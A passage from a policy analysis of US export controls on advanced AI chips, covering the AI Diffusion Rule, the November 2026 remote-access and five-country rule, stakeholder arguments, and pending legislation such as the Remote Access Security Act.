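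The number of lawful customers can change which approach is cheaper. With 600 customers and the same 20 prohibited ones, both approaches cost $150 million. Above 600, investigating suspects is cheaper. A general rule therefore benefits from a threshold that excludes thousands of small customers, because BIS then avoids most of the cost of screening while still covering the largest training runs.

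Substitution can also reverse the result. Suppose half of the harm returns because customers that BIS stops switch to equally good suppliers. With the original 400 customers, the total rises to $195 million for screening everyone and $190 million for investigating suspects.

The cheaper option for BIS can differ from the cheaper option overall. If BIS pays only $10,000 of the cost of each application, it spends $4 million to screen 400 customers and $10 million on the ten investigations, compared with $30 million to investigate 30 suspects. With 1,000 customers, licensing would cost everyone together $60 million more than investigation, but BIS would spend only $20 million on it and still save $10 million. An agency short of investigators therefore has a reason to prefer general rules even when they cost the public more than they are worth.

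The harm done by a customer that screening misses is the least reliable estimate in any such comparison, because nobody can reliably put a value on a military-intelligence model or a stolen lead in AI. Officials who think one such model could decide a war will accept almost any burden from screening, while those who expect China to build it anyway will not.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest attempt to restrict advanced chips. Morrison Foerster describes it as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework. The United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and Britain, formed the most favoured tier. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption that licences would be denied. Most countries, including Malaysia, India, Switzerland and Poland, were in a middle tier.

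For each country in the middle tier, BIS planned to limit most licensed supplies to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. Companies could exceed the country limit if BIS approved them in advance and they met its security requirements. A buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if neither it nor its ultimate parent was based in a D:5 country or Macau.

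The rule would have made some of the hardest questions of proof unnecessary. Indosat's 32 racks in Jakarta were more than three times the yearly allowance. If BIS had enforced the rule, a purchase of that size would have needed a licence or advance approval, whatever the supplier knew about Indosat's customer. Before the racks left the factory, BIS could have asked who would use them.

But the rule covered a great many lawful buyers to find a few prohibited ones. A Swiss university and a Polish hospital group would have drawn on limited national allowances because some Southeast Asian data centres had Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American partners protested. In May 2025, two days before most requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with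 dozens of countries placed in the second tier.

Those objections to the rule's breadth were reasonable, but BIS had no replacement ready. That month it issued the policy statement on AI training and the guidance on smuggling, both of which depended on what suppliers knew. The remote-access rule came eighteen months later.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so its record cannot show whether the limits would have worked. But the rule's withdrawal shows that a general restriction needs support from the countries it covers, or at least from the companies that have to apply it. BIS could have kept a narrower version for large data centres in countries with a known smuggling problem, and in November 2026 it adopted something close to that.

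### Case-by-case review for H200-class chips

In January 2026, BIS moved H200-class chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review, which relaxed a general restriction without removing it. BIS said it was acting to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence".

Most of the conditions protect American supply. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It must keep total shipments to China and Macau at or below 50% of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The recipient must screen its remote users.

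The 50% limit allows more chips to go to China as American sales grow. For example, if an exporter had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to ship up to 100,000 to China. Those chips would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.6 billion, more than 130 times the threshold that later applied to remote access. BIS could still refuse the application.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports and for Chinese companies' sites outside China, without explaining why it treated these differently from exports to China. A Chinese developer could therefore hope for a licence for H200s in Shanghai but not for the same chips in its own data centre in Johor, where American officials could inspect them more easily.

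The November 2026 rule added another odd result. BIS now reviews a large rental to that developer case by case, even if the chips are in Johor, but presumes denial if the developer wants to own them. One possible justification is that a provider can cut off a customer that breaks the licence conditions, whereas an owner keeps the chips. But BIS has not offered this explanation, and the developer can take its finished model away in either case.

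A more generous review policy does not guarantee sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by early December. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. The effect of a licensing policy also depends on the buyer's government and on what companies expect Washington to do next.

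### The November 2026 rule and the five countries

The November 2026 rule combines two of the broadest tools. Section 744.24 covers a class of customers in every country. A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries.

BIS gave different reasons for the two parts. For § 744.24, it cited weapons development, cyber-attacks, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation" as dangers of giving Chinese companies this much computing power. For the five countries, it cited "an unacceptable risk of diversion". The first part is therefore aimed mainly at chips that stay in place but are used by the wrong customer, and the second at chips that may be moved.

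The country requirement also makes up for a weakness in § 744.24, which does not cover a manufacturer if a data centre has deceived it about a Beijing client. A shipment to Malaysia needs a licence regardless of what the manufacturer knows, so BIS can examine the data centre before the servers leave.

Unlike § 744.24, the country requirement has no computing threshold. A Malaysian bank that wants eight H100s to detect fraud needs a supplier with a licence, unless a licence exception applies, even if the bank has never had a Chinese customer. The rule is certain to burden this buyer, with almost no benefit to security.

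An American company can receive the same chips in Malaysia without this licence if the supplier reports to BIS, which Stan says it must do monthly. This greatly reduces the number of applications, since American cloud companies are large buyers in the region, and it gives them an advantage over local competitors. American ownership is only a rough sign of low risk. BIS can argue that American parents are easier to inspect and punish, but Hao Global, which pleaded guilty in the Texas smuggling case, is based in Houston.

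The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This lets BIS respond if suspicious orders move from Malaysia to a country that the rule does not yet cover. BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions, a lower status in the export-control system and new licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion. These threats go beyond any measure against a data centre, because they could affect exporters with no connection to chips, such as those selling palm oil or furniture.

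The process was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, but The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported shortly beforehand that Commerce was completing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule came amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense scrutiny by Congress. Political pressure may explain the timing, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good.

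BIS made the text public on 16 November and put it into effect three days later. Companies can still comment, but the rule already affects their business. BIS had some reason to keep the notice period short, because customers might have rushed to ship chips before the deadline. The 90 days for existing services protect some operators, but a provider about to sign its first large Chinese customer had only three days to prepare.

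### The arguments over the rule

#### Industry

The chip industry's best argument against general restrictions is that they lead lawful customers to avoid American products. A Thai telecoms company may choose a Chinese chip if buying an American one means waiting for the US government's permission and disclosing its customers. Once it has trained its engineers on the Chinese system, it may never return. American companies would lose sales, and the US government would lose the leverage of controlling future supplies.

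Chinese developers' choices suggest that this danger is limited for now. The developer with the suitcases flew hard drives to Malaysia to use Nvidia chips even though Huawei sold AI chips at home. BIS has also warned foreign companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips may violate American rules. But the industry's argument will get stronger as Chinese chips improve, and it is already stronger for customers that only run finished models.

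Nvidia has a financial interest in the argument. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks accused the company at a Senate hearing on 3 December of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill on chip exports and then claiming to support the current one. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, said he did not recall making the comment Banks cited. Nvidia's argument could still be right, but its lobbying is a reason to prefer evidence about what customers have bought to a supplier's predictions.

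Nvidia has also offered a private alternative to regulation. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The software could help find missing chips at little cost to BIS. It would be less useful against a remote user, because a chip rented to a developer in Beijing stays in the data center where it is supposed to be.

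#### Security advocates

Security advocates' central point is that a customer gets the military benefit of a chip by using it, regardless of who owns it. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a paper from the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, argues that foreign adversaries should not be able to access through the cloud what they cannot buy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, praised the November rule on similar grounds in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

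This argument is persuasive for a developer that controls thousands of chips for a year. It is weaker for a customer that rents 50 chips for a weekend, because BIS would need to screen a huge number of lawful users to prevent a small amount of training. The threshold is a reasonable response to that difference, but one developer can rent just under the limit from each of several unlinked data centres. Security advocates can fairly say that the threshold encourages developers to split their orders.

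Some security advocates would reject the January 2026 policy for the same reason. If a Chinese company's remote use of H200s threatens the United States, sending the chips to China is hardly safer. The administration could reply that it reviews each export and imposes conditions. It now does the same for remote access, so the two policies are less contradictory than they look. They still rest on different judgements about how dangerous the chips are.

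#### Governments in Southeast Asia

Governments in the region have to deal with the economic effects of a US rule. *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (The Star, 2026) reports that the restrictions could expose weaknesses in Malaysia's data-centre boom, particularly in projects that depend on Chinese demand. Investors were already questioning the industry's financing and returns. *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (Thailand Business News, 2026) reports that the limits on serving Chinese companies may hurt planned data centres in Thailand worth 750 billion baht, more than $20 billion. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

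A Malaysian official could object that renting computers to a Chinese company is lawful in Malaysia and that the United States has no right to require a license for it. The United States can answer that it is attaching conditions to American technology, which Malaysia is free not to buy. This is a good legal answer, but it is less convincing in practice because few other chips can do the same work. The American case would also be stronger if local companies with good controls could earn the treatment that American-owned companies receive automatically.

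The objection matters for enforcement because BIS needs these governments to share records and allow inspections. They may be less willing to do so after BIS has publicly named their countries as diversion risks. They may also cooperate more to get off the list, but the rule gives them little guidance on how to do that. BIS has explained the penalties for tolerating evasion in more detail than the requirements for removal.

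#### China

China's objections go beyond this rule. In July 2026, when Congress was adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The strongest Chinese argument against § 744.24 would be that it judges companies by their nationality, since a Shanghai hospital and a missile laboratory need the same licence if they rent the same number of chips.

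American officials can reply that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it hard to separate the two in advance, and that the hospital can still get a licence. The strength of this reply depends on how BIS uses its discretion. If BIS approves well-documented medical projects, case-by-case review will have done what individual enforcement could not. If it refuses nearly every applicant, the review will in practice be a presumption of denial.

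China can also retaliate. It suspended its limits on rare-earth exports in a deal that also had the United States suspend the Affiliates Rule. A general restriction is easy to trade away because it affects thousands of companies and the executive branch can suspend it with one notice. The government would find it harder to bargain over a criminal conviction. The risk that a general rule will be suspended gives companies a reason to doubt how long it will last, and Congress a reason to put the limits in a statute.

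### What Congress may change

BIS can already regulate some remote use of chips without treating that use as an export. It can set conditions on chips when they leave a factory, require a licence when their use changes abroad, and restrict US persons' support for weapons work and military intelligence. But it has no general power to require a licence just because a foreign customer logs in.

The Remote Access Security Act would supply that power. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. In April 2025, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new version 51 to 0, according to Latham & Watkins. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that the House considered it in January 2026 under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and the bill easily won that majority.

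The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the president can control. BIS could then license it and penalise violations, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. Its definition of remote access covers a foreign person who uses a network to reach an American-controlled item from somewhere else, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS could use this power even for a Chinese company's ordinary training run in Virginia.

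Passing the act would not by itself prohibit that run. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses need a licence. It could choose a narrow rule covering large AI clusters or a much broader one that also covers ordinary software. The 2024 version of the act mentioned quantum computers, and the current Senate version mentions AI models that could conduct offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights.

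The definition also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a much lower standard than knowledge under the EAR, but the phrase describes the foreign person's access and does not clearly cover a provider that carelessly allows it. BIS would need to state in its regulations whether a provider could be penalised for failing to notice who its customer was. If so, providers would largely lose the advantage of asking few questions.

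A company facing a penalty under § 744.24 might argue in its defence that Congress would not need the bill to grant power over remote access if BIS already had that power. It could also cite Senator McCormick's claim that BIS does not have it. BIS could answer that § 744.24 regulates the supply and transfer of chips abroad, which the existing statute clearly allows. That answer is strong for a new shipment but weaker for a data centre that keeps the same servers and accepts a new customer, because BIS then has to show that the change of customer amounts to an in-country transfer.

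The defence bill was moving faster in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee had reported its version on 16 June, and the House had passed its own on 22 July. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to including the chip measures by agreeing to add three bills, according to Faisal. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

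Faisal describes the three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

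The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three, but Faisal reports that the package also contains language, backed by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres. If that language gives BIS the power it lacks, the separate act matters less. The language may cover only foreign data centres, however, which would leave out chips in the United States. If the Senate does not pass the separate act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the act will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

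The 30-day review in the AI Overwatch Act would change the January 2026 policy more than the November rule did. BIS could still judge an H200 application case by case, but Congress might then overrule it. An exporter would need to convince both BIS and legislators, who may include no engineers and can vote on political grounds. Supporters see the review as a check on an administration that might trade security for a commercial deal.
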